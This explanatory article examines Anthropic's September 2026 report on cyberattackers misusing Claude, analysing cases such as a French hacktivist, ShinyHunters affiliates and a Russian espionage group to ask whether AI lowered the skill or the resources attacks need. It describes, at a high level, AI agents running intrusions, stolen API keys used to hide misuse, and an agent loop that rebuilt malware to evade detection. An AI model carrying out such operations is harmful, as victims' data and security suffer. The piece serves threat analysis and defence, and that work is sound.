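# Anthropic's September 2026 claim that AI lowers the skill and resources needed for sophisticated cyberattacks

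## What did Anthropic claim in September 2026?

Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude AI models. On 10 September 2026 its Threat Intelligence team published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of case studies about people who tried to use Claude to do harm. It covers activity the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, covert influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, dangerous biological research, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers to copy its abilities. The Next Web, in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, described it as the company's most detailed account of Claude misuse.

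In the first chapter, on cyber operations, Anthropic argued that AI now lets attackers with less skill, fewer people and less money run operations that used to take a well-resourced team. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, so the cases reflect what attackers could do with models somewhat below its best. It also warned that these are not typical cases of misuse.

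### Terms

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *threat intelligence* as information about threats that has been combined, analysed or enriched to guide decisions. A list of malicious network addresses is only data, as IEEE's *Cyber threat intelligence* explains. It becomes intelligence when an analyst works out which adversary is likely to attack a given organisation, how, and what the organisation should do first. Security companies usually work from the traces attackers leave, such as malware samples and network records. Anthropic's team can also see what attackers ask Claude to do and what Claude does for them.

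A threat actor is a person or group that carries out or attempts a cyberattack. Anthropic assigns GTG ("Generative Threat Group") numbers to the actors it has seen abusing AI.

The kill chain is the sequence of stages in an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares a malicious file or tool (weaponization), gets it to the victim (delivery), uses a flaw to make it run (exploitation), plants software that stays in place (installation), opens a channel for directing that software (command and control) and then does what they came to do, such as stealing data (actions on objectives). A defender can stop the attack by blocking any one stage. Anthropic sees a larger risk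 in AI helping at every stage than in AI writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, which is what some commentators worry about most.

An AI agent is a model that runs tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. For example, it might scan a network, read the results and use them to choose its next tool. An agent framework is the software around the model that splits up the work, passes it to agents and keeps records between sessions.

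One such framework is PentAGI, an open-source project that anyone can download. It is made for penetration testing, in which organisations have their own systems attacked to find weak points. According to Help Net Security's *PentAGI*, an orchestrator agent receives a goal and coordinates three specialists, one to research known vulnerabilities, one to plan the attack and one to run commands. Anthropic found that several of the attackers it identified used public frameworks of this kind, or adaptations of them, so they did not have to build their own.

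### Four claims under one heading

Anthropic claimed in a heading that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It cited a hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker), several financially motivated criminals and a state espionage operator. The hacktivist used stolen API keys, secret codes that let software use a paid service on their owner's account. Each attacker sustained a campaign against many victims. Anthropic said such campaigns would have required many skilled operators and specialist knowledge a year earlier.

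The heading applies the word "sophisticated" to both attacks and attackers. A sophisticated attack looks advanced in its tools, scale and coordination, all of which an investigator can observe. A sophisticated attacker could be a highly skilled person or an organisation with plenty of staff and money. The sentence after the heading describes a "labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals, which is mostly a matter of resources, although most readers will take the heading to be about skill. The state espionage operator is also an awkward example because a state service is sophisticated in both senses. Its campaign may show that AI makes such attackers more productive, but it cannot show that attacks no longer need them.

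The thesis contains four claims that are worth separating, because each could be true while another is false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Anthropic's boldest claim is that AI autonomy lowers "the skill threshold" for a cyberattack campaign. It wrote that operators in the criminal cases it reported often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the specifics to the AI. Testing this claim requires knowing what an attacker could do without AI and where they would have got stuck.

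Anthropic also claimed that attackers need fewer people and less money. Reconnaissance, exploitation, tool development and sorting stolen data all take labour, and that labour used to set well-resourced operations apart. Attackers now give this work to models, which do it quickly and in parallel. The relevant evidence is how many people, how much time and how much money an operation takes. A single expert doing the work of ten people would support this claim but would not show that attacks require less skill.

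Anthropic claimed that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, investigators had for decades read a sophisticated operation as a sign of a state and a crude one as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals. Near the end of the chapter, Anthropic wrote that the main difference between criminal groups and states is "no longer sophistication but intent", because AI gives both "the same set of advanced capabilities". This could follow from cheaper labour alone, without any fall in the skill required. Cases in which an attack's apparent sophistication misled investigators, or would have misled them, would help confirm the claim.

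Finally, Anthropic made the economic claim that "previously marginal targets" become worth attacking because AI cuts the cost of an attack and leaves the possible payoff much the same. To use invented figures, if breaking into a small firm yields $300 on average and takes $500 of a skilled person's time, a criminal who counts costs will leave it alone. If AI cuts that cost to $20, the attack becomes worthwhile. Evidence for this claim would be a change in who gets attacked.

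### Uplift and the missing comparison

In the chapter, Anthropic measured AI's contribution by uplift, which it defined as the "AI capability boost, or how much more harm was caused with AI versus without". It looked at uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. The definition combines capability and harm, but an attacker may gain a new capability without causing extra harm, for instance because the victim's defences hold.

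On either reading, uplift is the difference between the operation that took place and the one the same attacker would have run without AI. Only the first leaves any evidence. For example, Anthropic reported breaches that took two or three hours, which measures speed. Measuring uplift also requires an estimate of how long the same person would have needed with earlier tools. Anthropic itself noted that criminals were already scanning the internet automatically for weak systems and trading stolen passwords before they had AI.

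Researchers who try to put numbers on uplift therefore begin with a baseline. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack. They first estimated the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, drawing on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. Then they estimated how AI would change each part of the calculation. The calculation has four parts, and in its simplest form they multiply:

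expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success does $100,000 of damage. The expected harm is $5 million a year. It doubles to $10 million if AI lets the same 100 people make twice as many attempts. It also doubles if AI instead lets 100 newcomers, who could not have attacked anyone before, do as well as the existing attackers. AI has made up for missing skill only in the second case.

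### The skill barrier and the resource barrier

The skill barrier is the knowledge an attacker needs for an operation to succeed. The resource barrier is the people, time, money, tools and computing power the operation requires.

A criminal who has bought working passwords for fifty companies can be stopped by the resource barrier or the skill barrier. An expert knows what to do inside each network but needs a day for each one, and gives up after ten for lack of time. A beginner with a free year gets into the first network but goes no further because they don't recognise what is there. If each had an AI agent that worked through all fifty networks over a weekend, an investigator who counted fifty breached companies could not tell from that number whether AI had saved an expert time or supplied a beginner with knowledge.

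Rodriguez and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They use "capability uplift" for AI that improves attackers' skills, so that more people can launch sophisticated attacks, and "throughput uplift" for AI that increases the scale and speed of attacks. They also say that advanced attacks have traditionally required time, expertise, tools and infrastructure. Expertise belongs to the skill barrier, and the other three belong mostly to the resource barrier.

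The two barriers overlap because money buys skill. Long before AI models wrote usable code, a criminal who could not write malware could rent it or hire someone who could write it. So even when AI clearly did something the attacker could not do, the right comparison may be with what the attacker could have bought. In that case, AI has made skill cheaper, which is a smaller change than making it available for the first time.

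### The limits Anthropic set on its thesis

Near the end of the chapter, Anthropic narrowed its argument, writing that none of the operations depended on an "entirely novel technique". The attackers relied on stolen credentials, network devices that lacked the latest fixes, exposed services, phishing, and SQL injection, an old method of slipping database commands into a website's input. Some did find new flaws, but these were of familiar kinds, which is different from inventing a new kind of attack. One group used AI to hunt for zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, and the hacktivist broke into websites through an undocumented WordPress flaw. In Anthropic's account, the change was in the economics of attacks.

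This limit means the attacks were sophisticated in their scale, custom tools and coordination of many tasks at once, but much less so in their basic methods. It also suggests that much of the knowledge AI supplied was already in manuals and on forums, where a patient person could have found it. AI may still have saved that person months of study, which would lower the skill barrier, but that is different from giving them a state's secrets.

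In the other passage, Anthropic wrote that people had kept the decisions that mattered most to them. They remained heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing what the AI had found. How much else they did varied widely. Some attackers chatted with Claude as an engineering assistant. Others had it run commands inside victims' networks while a person made each targeting decision. In the most autonomous cases, groups of agents worked against several victims for hours or days with very little supervision.

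The tasks that people kept also require expertise. An extortionist has to judge which data will frighten a victim, how much to demand and how to collect the money safely. A spy has to know which ministry or supplier is worth targeting. If AI does the technical work, attackers need less technical skill, but someone with no experience of crime or espionage may still be unable to run the whole operation. Greater AI autonomy also doesn't always mean more harm, since according to Anthropic, a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

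### How the claim developed

Anthropic had been moving towards this claim for about a year and a half, in increasingly confident language. Its March 2025 report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*, published on 23 April 2025, described a novice with limited coding skills who used Claude to turn a simple script generator into a malware builder with a full graphical interface, designed to evade security software. Anthropic concluded that AI could "potentially flatten the learning curve for malicious actors". It had not confirmed that anyone had used the malware in the real world, so the case was evidence that a beginner could produce a more advanced tool, but not that the tool had been used in a successful attack.

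By August 2025 Anthropic had dropped the word "potentially". Its summary that month, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), stated that AI "has lowered the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime". One of the cases behind that statement concerns the skill an attack requires, and another concerns the resources.

Anthropic called the better-known one "vibe hacking". An attacker used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and then threatened to publish it. The full *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) put the ransom demands at $75,000 to $500,000, occasionally more. Claude harvested passwords, moved through networks and studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, so the set of decisions that people keep for themselves is not fixed.

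However, this attacker was not a beginner. They had given Claude Code a file setting out their preferred methods, and Anthropic described them as a "sophisticated cybercriminal". Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, also spoke of sophisticated actors in an interview with The Verge, which OODA Loop quoted in *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. He said that one such actor could now do work that might once have taken a team of them, which is a claim about the resource barrier.

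The other case was about skill. A seller based in the UK used Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that, without Claude, the seller appeared unable to write or fix the encryption or evasion features. This case is much closer to what the September 2026 heading describes, although the seller did not have to use the ransomware in an intrusion. The same report contained an early version of the claim about identity. Anthropic wrote that assumptions about how an actor's sophistication relates to an attack's complexity "no longer hold when AI can provide instant expertise".

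In November 2025, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* made a more cautious claim, that less experienced and less resourced groups could "potentially" carry out large attacks like the state-sponsored one Anthropic had found. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the campaign's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

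## Did attackers with little evident skill run sophisticated operations?

Two of Anthropic's cases are the most relevant to whether AI lowers the skill attackers need. GTG-50029 is a French-speaking hacktivist who broke into political organisations and published people's private data. GTG-50014 is a group of criminals who broke into companies and demanded money. Anthropic suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, which has a long history of large data thefts.

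In each case, AI may have supplied knowledge that the attackers lacked, or it may have helped people who already had it do more. Anthropic did not report what any of these attackers could do before they used Claude, so the evidence is indirect. It consists mostly of which tasks required expertise, whether the person or the AI seems to have done them, and what the attackers' habits and mistakes suggest about their experience.

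### The hacktivist's campaign

In spring 2026 the hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. Loupia (2026) reported in *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d'organisations d'extrême droite*, published on the French technology site Clubic, that the targets had ties to the French far right. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had gained internal access to at least 14 of them. The hacktivist copied an estimated 12 to 26 GB of databases. The stolen data included records of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, data from a payment provider and student applications, some of them from minors.

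The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. They built a scanner that searched public software packages for keys their owners had left exposed, checked which ones worked and switched between them. With these keys, the hacktivist's requests to Claude blended in with those of the legitimate owners.

The scanner is a clue to what this person could do without Claude. They needed a working key before they could use Claude on someone else's account, so they may have written the scanner, or an early version of it, on their own. That would make them a competent programmer who knew where companies tend to leak secrets. But they could also have started with a bought key, an ordinary account or a different AI model. Paquette (2026) reported in *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d'extrême droite* that at least one other AI model, a Chinese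 one, helped collect and sort the personal data. Anthropic credited the scanner to the hacktivist and did not say whether an AI wrote any of its code.

Once they had access, the hacktivist ran Claude inside a framework that managed several sub-agents. These agents studied each target from outside and after getting past the login, reviewed code, and checked findings from different AI models. Anthropic named the hacktivist among the attackers who used public frameworks such as PentAGI, so the hacktivist may not have designed much of this division of tasks. Setting up such a framework takes some technical ability, but far less than designing one.

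Exploiting an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, probably required more expertise than any other part of the campaign. The flaw let the hacktivist create an administrator account without a valid password, and the exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. Claude helped write and debug the exploit and build a private test setup for it, all in the same session.

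Anthropic did not say whether the hacktivist or one of the code-reviewing agents found the flaw. Turning a known flaw of this kind into working code is a programming task, which coding models do well. Finding it requires understanding how WordPress behaves in an unusual situation that other researchers had apparently overlooked. If the hacktivist found it and then asked Claude for the code, they were already a capable security researcher. If an agent found it, AI made the most expert contribution to the campaign, and the case is strong evidence that AI lowers the skill barrier.

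Another break-in was much simpler. A platform for managing political campaigns had left a search function exposed, and the hacktivist told their agents to query it repeatedly. The agents took about 140,000 records, including users' political opinions. Copying data out of an open search function is tedious but takes little knowledge. A short script could have done it before AI agents existed, so the agents mainly saved labour here.

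The hacktivist's behaviour inside the victims' systems looks more professional. On one website they planted a webshell, a small script that lets an attacker send commands to the server through the site. They built it while discovering the weakness that let them upload it. They installed a plugin that captured the passwords people typed and encrypted them for later collection. They also tampered with the backups, so restoring the site from one would have reinfected it.

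Someone had evidently thought about what the victim would do after discovering the break-in. An experienced attacker would do so, but an AI agent told to keep access as long as possible might too, because attackers have used these methods for years and they are widely documented. Anthropic described all of these steps as the hacktivist's actions and did not say who proposed them.

At a media outlet, the hacktivist added a script to the website that recorded identifying features of thousands of visitors' browsers, in order to pick out the editorial staff and take over their accounts. The human contribution is easier to see here because the hacktivist chose to target journalists, even though software can sort the browser data.

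Anthropic gave the most emphasis to fafsearch, a search service for doxxing (exposing people's private information). The hacktivist loaded it with tens of millions of rows of data, including national health identifiers and data from justice-system breaches, and added data they had stolen themselves. Visitors to a set of dark-web sites could then search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. The service matched records from separate leaks, standardized phone and identity numbers, and ranked the results. Anthropic stressed that one person had created all of it.

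Building fafsearch was ordinary software engineering put to a harmful use. A company that wanted to search several messy databases would need the same components and would hire software developers to build them. One person with a coding agent can now do that job, so fafsearch is good evidence that AI lowers the resources needed. It is weaker evidence that AI lowers the skill needed to break into systems, because building it did not require that skill. Much of its reach also came from leaked data that the hacktivist reused from earlier thefts.

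Anthropic placed this campaign among its most autonomous cases, but the hacktivist still had to decide whom to attack, what to look for and what to publish. Those decisions required political conviction more than criminal experience. A hacktivist who wants to expose people only has to publish, unlike an extortionist. So if AI does let newcomers run whole operations, hacktivism should be one of the first places this happens.

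### Was this hacktivist "low-level"?

Anthropic opened its account of the case by arguing that AI was turning "low-level 'hacktivists' into advanced persistent threats". An advanced persistent threat is the security industry's name for a capable attacker, often a state, that stays inside its targets for a long time. This general claim about hacktivists applies to GTG-50029 only if this person was a low-level hacktivist before using AI. Anthropic offered no evidence of that, such as a record of cruder attacks or of failed attempts without AI.

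The campaign suggests that the attacker had at least moderate technical ability. A beginner could have asked an AI model for a scanner that searches software packages for keys, but they would first have had to know that people leave keys there and that stolen keys would both pay for the campaign and hide it. Claude or another model may have suggested the idea, though that is less likely if the scanner came first. Anthropic did not give the order of events.

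The hacktivist may not have worked alone. Anthropic described a single actor, and CyberScoop called them a lone hacktivist, but Paquette, who investigated the attacks for the French news site L'Informé, left open whether one hacker or a team was behind them. If several people shared the work, an expert among them might have found the WordPress flaw while someone else built the search service. The campaign would then be less remarkable, because a group would have had more people and a wider range of skills.

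### The ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale well before AI agents could run attacks. ITPro's *US extradites French ShinyHunters hacker, faces 123 years in prison* linked the group to a spree of breaches in 2020 and 2021. Its methods have ranged from stolen cloud storage to zero-day exploits, according to Sekoia's *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters*, and it has outlasted arrests, the closure of criminal forums and the conviction of its founders. Büyükkaya, writing for the security company EclecticIQ, described a business in which members of allied groups very likely made the phone calls that tricked employees into giving up access, corrupt insiders provided another way in, and the leader offered stolen datasets for more than $1 million per company.

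Given this record, AI cannot explain how the collective became able to carry out large thefts. The record is weaker evidence about the individuals Anthropic caught, because Anthropic only suspected that they were affiliates and noted that they seemed to use their own tools and methods. An affiliate could have taken part in the earlier breaches or joined only recently.

Anthropic introduced the case by saying it had found several "advanced threat actors" who used AI to speed up their opportunistic crimes. That describes capable people doing more work, which is a claim about resources rather than skill. It is hard to reconcile with the claim in the chapter's heading that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers.

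GTG-50014 covers several operators, so the impressive figures in the case belong to different people. A reader who combines them will imagine one attacker with a range of abilities that perhaps no single operator had.

#### 1.8 million apps

One French-speaking operator, who used the name frkoo among others, searched Android apps for secrets such as passwords and access tokens. Developers sometimes write these directly into an app's code, where anyone who unpacks the app can read them. Frkoo downloaded 1.8 million different apps from several app stores, unpacked them and searched them with a ready-made tool. Frkoo's system then tested the secrets it found and posted the working ones to a Telegram group, sorted into more than 100 types. A second system gathered access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic linked to frkoo began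 with secrets from these two systems.

The 1.8 million apps are the largest number in the case, but they are poor evidence that AI replaced hacking skill. The operation repeated the same few steps on each app, using ten rented cloud machines. Ordinary automation can do that, and Anthropic did not say what Claude contributed to it. Claude may have written the code that tied the steps together. Even so, frkoo had to know that apps contain secrets and have some use for thousands of them.

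Frkoo also ran a shop that sold stolen payment-card records and a service for searching leaked French databases. Both suggest that Frkoo already knew the criminal market, including where to find customers and what they would buy. Frkoo was still developing the shop with AI during the campaign, so Claude may have written part of its software too, but knowing the market is separate from being able to write the software.

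#### One token and three hours

In another breach, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. A developer's token normally gives access to only part of a company's systems. To gain full control, an attacker has to work out what the token can reach, find other credentials or overly broad permissions, use them to get into a more powerful account, and repeat the process.

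An AI agent could help a great deal with this, because every company arranges its cloud differently and an agent can read unfamiliar settings and documentation much faster than a person. Beginners and experts would both benefit.

The three hours therefore do not show whether Claude or the operator came up with the method, and Anthropic did not describe what the operator told the agent to do. An instruction to take over the account by any means would suggest that Claude supplied the method, while an instruction to check one particular permission would suggest that the operator already knew it.

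#### One supplier and 200 customers

A third affiliate appeared to specialise in supply-chain theft, in which an attacker breaks into one company to reach its customers' data. This affiliate breached an online software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. They then copied a session store, where a service keeps the digital passes of signed-in users. It held more than 2,100 sets of access tokens for Microsoft accounts at more than 40 organisations. This took about 34 hours, and Anthropic wrote that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work".

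The tokens were in one store, and anyone who could read it could copy them together, so the average of about one set of tokens a minute does not mean that the attacker broke into an account every minute. The supplier had also gathered the 200 customers' data in one place, so taking it did not require 200 separate intrusions. The number of victims depended mostly on how many customers the supplier had.

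Attackers had also used this approach before. In September 2025, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported on a breach at Salesloft, a sales software maker that says it has more than 5,000 customers. The thieves took valid tokens for hundreds of online services that customers could connect to Salesloft's product, including Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft Azure. The affiliate in Anthropic's case did not need Claude to come up with the idea of stealing from a supplier to reach its customers, because anyone who followed the news would have known it.

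Anthropic's statement that agents did nearly all of the work is still the best evidence in GTG-50014 that AI replaced skill. If it is accurate, the operator's own technical ability played little part once the agents had started. But people often delegate work they could do themselves, as a senior engineer does when they let an agent write all of their code. The affiliate's apparent specialism also suggests that they had a preferred method and had learned somewhere that suppliers are worth the effort.

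Anthropic gave more detail about Claude's role in another supply-chain breach, which led to the theft of data from thousands of customer organisations. The attacker got in through cross-site scripting, an old type of flaw that lets an attacker use a website to run code in someone else's browser. Claude then helped them identify and understand the supplier's programming and login interfaces, create tokens with more privileges and build tools for exporting data in bulk.

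The word "understand" means Claude explained something the attacker did not know, which was how one supplier's interfaces worked. An expert would also have had to look that up, so the detail fits a skilled attacker in a hurry as well as an unskilled one.

The same attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. Companies pay these rewards to outsiders who report security flaws. If the claim is true, the companies accepted the attacker's reports as valid, which suggests skill unless an AI model found the flaws and wrote the reports. The attacker also seems to have collected other people's bounty reports to learn about particular targets, as someone familiar with the security world would.

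### What Anthropic means by "vibe hacking"

Anthropic (2025) used "vibe hacking" to mean using coding agents to carry out operations inside victims' networks. In September 2026 it used the term for a looser style of direction, in which the operator gives the AI a general goal, such as using a stolen credential or fetching data from a broad set of targets. The AI then examines the victim's systems, writes and runs scripts, summarises the results and tries again until it has finished.

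The 2025 definition covered only what the agent does. The 2026 description adds that, very often, the operator "may not directly understand each target environment". This is the closest Anthropic came to describing the skill of the criminals in GTG-50014, and it is more relevant to the claim about skill than any of the timings.

The cautious "may not" leaves open that many of the operators did understand, and any gap in their understanding may have concerned only each target's environment. A skilled attacker can lack that knowledge too. An experienced penetration tester who enters a bank's network for the first time does not know what the bank calls its servers or where it keeps customer records but, unlike a beginner, knows how to find out.

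AI lowered the resource barrier if the operators were like the tester, and the skill barrier if they were like the beginner. Anthropic's sentence is true in both cases. Its remark that AI makes unique and obscure configurations clear to attackers is also true in both, because such configurations slow down experts too.

In vibe hacking, the difference between a beginner and an expert still shows when something goes wrong. An expert can see that an agent has misread a permission or is wasting time in an empty database, and can redirect it. A beginner can only accept the agent's summary or tell it to try again. People still reviewed the results, but that takes hacking skill only if they were checking the technical work rather than just looking through the stolen files for something valuable.

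### Careless operators

Anthropic described the ShinyHunters affiliates' operational security, meaning their efforts to hide themselves and their equipment, as "mixed". Frkoo had searched 1.8 million apps for secrets that developers had left in the code, but made the same mistake by exposing a proxy server with its password written into the code. They also exposed the address of one of their servers and several tokens for their Telegram bots, and uploaded material to a public website from inside a victim's network.

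This could mean that AI let the operator run an attack they did not understand. An agent that sets up a server quickly may put a password straight into the code, and an operator who does not read the code, or would not recognise the problem, will leave it there. If so, the attack looks advanced because the agent was good at attacking, but it is poorly concealed because nobody asked the agent to check the concealment.

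But skilled criminals can be careless too. In November 2025, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) traced "Rey", the technical operator and public face of Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters, to a real identity and contacted his father. The group, which is thought to combine ShinyHunters with two other gangs, spent that year stealing data from dozens of major corporations and extorting them. Breaking into systems and staying anonymous take different skills, and some criminals who are good at breaking in are impatient or overconfident about hiding their identity.

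Frkoo's mistakes therefore show uneven skill, but not which parts of it came from AI. They do count against the idea that AI raises every user to the standard of a state service. Agents that could help take over a company's cloud in three hours could presumably also have flagged a password in frkoo's code. Frkoo either did not ask or did not act on the answer, and the operator still had to know what to ask.

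### Which explanation fits better?

The ShinyHunters operations are better explained by AI increasing how much work the affiliates could do than by AI supplying skills they lacked. Anthropic called the affiliates advanced, the collective had carried out large thefts for years, and the affiliates relied on known methods. At least one of them ran an established kind of criminal business, and another claimed income from bug bounties. The main evidence against this explanation is that agents did nearly all the work in one breach, along with the general remark about vibe hacking. Some affiliates may well have been beginners, but Anthropic did not identify any particular operator as one.

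The hacktivist is a more likely case of AI supplying knowledge that an attacker lacked. Unlike a group, they had no known criminal record. They also moved quickly between very different tasks, and Claude helped develop the exploit for the WordPress flaw. One person rarely has experience in all of finding software flaws, keeping access to hacked websites, tracking browsers and building search engines, so even a specialist in one of these fields would probably have needed help with the others.

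An explanation between these two may fit the hacktivist best. They could have been a good programmer with little experience of breaking into systems. They could then write a scanner, install an agent framework and judge whether a search service worked, while relying on AI for the parts specific to hacking. In that case, AI would have lowered the skill barrier for people who can already program. This would matter because many people can program and most of them have never attacked anyone. But it would be a much smaller change than enabling somebody with no technical background to run the same campaign.

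Evidence from victims is unlikely to answer this question. An investigator may find a webshell on a hacked server but usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it, let alone whether the attacker could have written it without AI. ANSSI (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, said early in the year that it knew of no cyberattacks on French targets that used AI. There may have been none at the time, or AI may already have been used in attacks that looked ordinary to the victims.

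Anthropic can better judge the attackers' skill because it can see some of what they asked Claude. Someone who asks what an access token is has less skill than someone who corrects Claude's mistaken assumption about what the token permits. The records could also show whether the hacktivist or Claude first brought up the WordPress flaw. They would be incomplete for anyone who also used other models, as the hacktivist apparently did, because a question that looks expert may have come from another model's answer.

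## What did AI add for attackers who were already capable?

AI's contribution is easier to judge when investigators already know something about the attackers, as they do for two groups in Anthropic's chapter. GTG-20006 appears to belong to a Russian intelligence service with a long record of espionage. GTG-10007 is a group of Chinese speakers that included two computing students, one of whom was looking for a job in offensive security. Both groups already had technical knowledge, so the main question is which tasks they gave to AI and how much more they did as a result.

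### GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group

Anthropic wrote that its attribution of GTG-20006 was consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard. The US and UK governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, according to Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), a July report on the group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi. The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

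Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group targeted, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. This number covers planning and reconnaissance as well as live attacks, so the group did not necessarily break into all of them. It stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also exported mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

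The group used AI at every stage of its operations, but people did not give up the same amount of work at each one.

During reconnaissance, AI identified the email and remote-access systems that organisations used and searched public sources for people to phish. The group scanned such systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. A junior analyst could do this work for one organisation at a time, but AI agents can do it for many at once. Anthropic named GTG-20006 as an example of an operation in which a human still made each targeting decision. Those decisions reflected Russia's intelligence needs in its war in Ukraine, such as learning who supplies parts for military drones, and a state service would not need AI to identify those needs.

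GTG-20006 built AI workflows for the routine work of phishing: finding plausible web addresses, registering them, setting up the servers, sending the messages and watching for victims who respond. Staff might once have run each campaign themselves. According to Anthropic, people now stepped in mainly to refine the workflows' "skills", which are files of reusable instructions for Claude Code.

The group got in mainly through device code phishing. Some devices, such as televisions, have no convenient keyboard, so Microsoft lets people sign them in by entering a short code on a phone or computer. The attacker starts such a sign-in and tricks the victim into entering the code. The victim uses a genuine Microsoft page but ends up signing in the attacker. Microsoft reported that Midnight Blizzard had been doing this since August 2024, about a year and a half before the AI-assisted campaign it described.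 So the group already knew its main technique, and AI helped it carry that out with less work.

Once inside a victim's network, Claude ran commands, collected passwords and moved from one system to another. AI replaced the most skilled labour at this stage, because the work normally requires a person to interpret an unfamiliar network and choose the next step. Anthropic wrote that Claude did this "under the actor's direction", which could mean anything from approving a general plan to specifying each server. In the North African case, the group used stolen credentials for a remote-access device to take over the server that managed the organisation's accounts. Anthropic did not say how Claude and the operators divided that work.

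The group approached some of its targets indirectly. It compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, where it had prepared malware for their phones and computers. It then combined hotel guest records with data from the guests' devices to pick out people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. AI could help with the matching, but someone had to realise that a hotel's Wi-Fi supplier might be an easier way to reach an official than the official's own ministry. Anthropic did not credit Claude with that idea.

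AI may have saved the most time in data theft. Claude extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A spy who copies an entire mailbox still has to find the few messages that matter, and GTG-20006 was copying many mailboxes. The group also linked its own devices to victims' WhatsApp accounts and exported their Russian and Ukrainian conversations. The targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

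In another theft, the group took the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. The group recovered the design, parts list, suppliers and details of an unannounced product. Several days would be very fast for one person but less remarkable for a team of engineers, and Anthropic did not say how many people were involved or how much of the analysis Claude did.

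To keep its access, the group used AI to automate registering its own devices with victims' organisations, so that they looked like legitimate work computers. Scheduled jobs also renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. These jobs saved labour, but they do not necessarily mean that an AI model was making decisions, because a simple script can renew a token on a timer.

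### A partly borrowed toolkit

GTG-20006's toolkit included malware for Windows, Android and iPhones, but several of the tools, or at least their names, came from elsewhere.

DarkSword, the iPhone tool on Anthropic's list, is a chain of exploits that gives an attacker control of the phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reported that several surveillance companies and suspected state groups had used it since at least November 2025. A version leaked onto the internet a week after researchers identified it (Schneier, *DarkSword Malware*, 2026), and obtaining it then no longer required a state's resources.

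Another name on the list, MiniPlasma, matches a Windows exploit that an independent researcher released in May 2026. It uses a flaw that a Google researcher first reported to Microsoft in 2020 (The Hacker News, 2026). The group's Android malware was a rebranded version of an existing surveillance tool, and its WhatsApp system relied partly on an open-source library.

Anthropic wrote that the group managed and reworked all of its tools through AI-assisted workflows. AI appears to have helped the group combine and maintain tools that other people had created. That is useful to a spy agency, but it does not mean Claude gave the group the ability to break into an iPhone. The iPhone exploits probably took more expertise to develop than anything else in the toolkit.

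### The loop that rebuilt detected malware

Security products recognise much malware by its signature, a distinctive pattern in the file. Each time a security company adds a signature for an attacker's malware to its products, the attacker has to change the malware or write something new, which takes a programmer's time.

GTG-20006 used AI agents to monitor whether security products were detecting its malware. When one did, agents modified the malware, rebuilt it and checked it again until the products no longer flagged it. The new version then went onto temporary servers, ready for use in attacks. Anthropic called the process autonomous in one passage, but in another it wrote that the actor used Claude to find, change and redeploy the detected parts, so a person may have reviewed some of the new versions.

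Anthropic argued that this shifts the burden back to defenders. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a security company needs one day to produce a signature and the attacker's programmer needs three days to get around it. Each signature then delays the attacker by three days. If agents can rebuild the malware in an hour, the signature still takes a day to produce but delays the attacker by only an hour, and the programmer can spend those three days on other work.

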